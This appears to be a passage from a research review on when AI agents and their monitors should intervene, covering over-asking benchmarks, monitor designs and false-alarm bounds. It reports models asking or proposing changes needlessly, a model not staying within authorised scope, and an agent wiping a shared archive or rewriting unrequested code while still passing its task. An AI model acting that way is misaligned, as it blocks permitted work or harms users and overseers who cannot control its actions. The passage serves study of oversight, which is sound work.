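Frequent changes were not always a disadvantage. When small groups learned only the direction of the error, every model needed fewer rounds than the 9.3 that people took. The models in this study (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are also much older than those in FixedBench, so the size of the gap may have changed.

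Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a reward for keeping its number if it gave a coherent reason, and it learned to keep the number more often. As in FixedBench, inaction became more common once it could count as success, though here the change was made in the reward rather than the instruction.

### Newer models that ask too much

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, too late for it to be included in FixedBench and AgentAbstain. *ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside Claude-5-Sonnet and two other models on 4,320 logical problems about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. The model had to propose a solution, ask about a missing preference or objective, or suggest relaxing a constraint that made the problem impossible. The problems came in pairs, as in AgentAbstain.

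Here the models mostly made the opposite error. Half of the problems already contained enough information to act. For example, a group may not have said which of two apartments it prefers, but a third apartment is the best choice either way. A model that asks about every missing preference will ask here unnecessarily. Astra got 303 of the 2,160 problems in this half wrong (14%), mostly by asking or proposing a change when it could have gone ahead. It made only 18 errors on the other half, where it needed to ask or relax a constraint. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 errors on the first half and 83 on the second.

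The result depended heavily on the instructions. In a separate set of problems, Li and colleagues spelled out what a complete response must contain, and the share of pairs in which Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 76.7% to 98.3%.

These results do not show that newer models have stopped over-intervening, because the tests were single questions with no tools, so a wrong proposal could not break anything. The wording also listed asking among the permitted responses, while FixedBench's plain bug report did not include that option. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

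### When a monitor should step in

If an agent can't be relied on to hold back, a second system can monitor it and decide when to interrupt, but that system may also interrupt too often or too rarely. A common design interrupts when the estimated probability that the agent will fail passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that this is the wrong quantity to use, because interrupting may not help even when the risk of failure is high.

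Let h be everything that has happened in the run so far, Qᵢ(h) the expected result if the monitor makes intervention i, and Q_continue(h) the expected result if it lets the agent carry on. What matters is the difference,

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h).

This is like a margin over doing nothing, except that "doing nothing" now means that the monitor stays out.

Their main online test scores success as 1, failure as −1 and quitting as 0, and subtracts 0.05 for handing the task to a stronger model and 0.01 for each step. Suppose two runs would each last 20 steps, with or without a handover, and each has an 82% chance of failing if the agent carries on. A monitor given only that probability must treat the two runs alike, although the best action differs. Carrying on is worth 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.20 = −0.84 in both. In one run the stronger model would certainly succeed, so handing over is worth 0.75,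 a gain of 1.59 over carrying on. In the other it would certainly fail, so handing over is worth −1.25, a loss of 0.41, and the monitor should quit instead.

To learn the difference, the researchers replayed small agents to the same point in a task from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and tried each option from there. They measured regret, or how far the monitor's choice fell short of the best option. Two monitors had the same inputs, learning method and decision procedure, but the one that learned to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, while the one that learned to predict the result of intervening had a regret of 0.094.

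More accurate risk estimates did not solve the problem. When a monitor's estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed throughout that range. Correcting another monitor's confidence scores to match observed frequencies cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged.

In the online test, on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The trained monitor's average result was still only 0.03 above that of quitting every task at the start. Its advantage was also small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.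 The method requires an environment that researchers can replay. On a real server, they couldn't wipe an archive and then go back to see what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Stepping back again

Even good individual interventions can add up to a bad result. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built SURE-Act, a controller for agents that use tools. At each turn, it chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. They trained it by trying every permitted option at 1,036 points in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of everyday tasks. The controller predicts each option's success, cost and risk of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation, and picks the option that best balances the three.

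When the controller ran throughout each task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score by 0.071. The researchers then added a stopping rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the override rate fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than when the agent ran on its own. Two runs of the unmodified agent differed in score by less than 0.01.

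This happens because each training example recorded what happened when the controller forced one action and then left the agent alone. If the controller forces an action at nearly every turn, the rest of the run no longer resembles those examples, so choices that would work as a single intervention may work poorly when it keeps intervening.

On 89 unfamiliar families of tasks, the gain depended on how soon the controller stopped.

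| Identical proposals before the controller stops | Share of decisions overridden | Change in score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.007 |

Liu and colleagues could not show that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often, so much of the benefit may come from intervening rarely rather than from choosing the right moments. Critical errors increased even as scores improved, so the researchers describe this as a result about competence, not safety. It therefore does not support the idea that interfering less with an agent makes the agent less likely to do harm.

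### Limiting false interventions

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to decide how much evidence a monitor should have before it steps in. The monitor checks for simple warning signs, such as an agent repeating an earlier action and getting an error again. It learns combinations of these signs from past runs that people have labelled by whether the agent needed help. Because one warning is weak evidence, the monitor accumulates evidence across warnings as if it were placing bets.

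The monitor starts with a stake of 1. At each step it multiplies its wealth by

exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the warning appears and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is how often warnings appear in healthy runs, and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor intervenes when its wealth reaches 1/α. For example, let p₀ be 0.1, exp(λ) be 6 and α be 0.05. Each warning then multiplies the wealth by 4, and each quiet step multiplies it by 2/3. Three warnings in a row bring the wealth to 64, which is above the limit of 20, while two bring it only to 16.

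The rule works because the bet is fair or unfavourable in a healthy run. If the chance of a warning at each step is at most p₀, whatever has happened before, the wealth cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In practice, the monitor must learn p₀ and the warning signs from a limited number of runs. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on false interventions for this case, assuming that new runs resemble past ones of the same kind and that removing one past run would not change the learned monitor much. An agent that moves to a different kind of work would violate the first assumption.

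The monitor cut token use by 34% on a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, and raised the share of delivered results that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also interrupted 13.6% of the runs that needed no help. If the runs that needed no help were the ones that would have succeeded, these figures imply that the monitor stopped about 27 of every 100 runs, including two or three that would have succeeded.

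### Letting the agent carry on is not inaction

The default for all these monitors is to let the agent continue, whereas in an impact penalty's inaction baseline the agent itself does nothing. A monitor that never interferes therefore stays at its own default, even though the agent it watches may be making large changes. A false intervention is one that interrupts a run that would have succeeded at its task. If the task is to make a program pass its tests, a run can succeed even when the agent also rewrites code that nobody asked it to touch.

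Suppose the server agent is about to wipe the shared archive. Wiping it will free 400 GB and let the backup run, so training a monitor on successful backups would not teach it to stop the agent. A reviewer of the monitor's record would even count an interruption as a false alarm. But the interruption would have prevented 90 points of damage, measured against a server that the agent had left alone.
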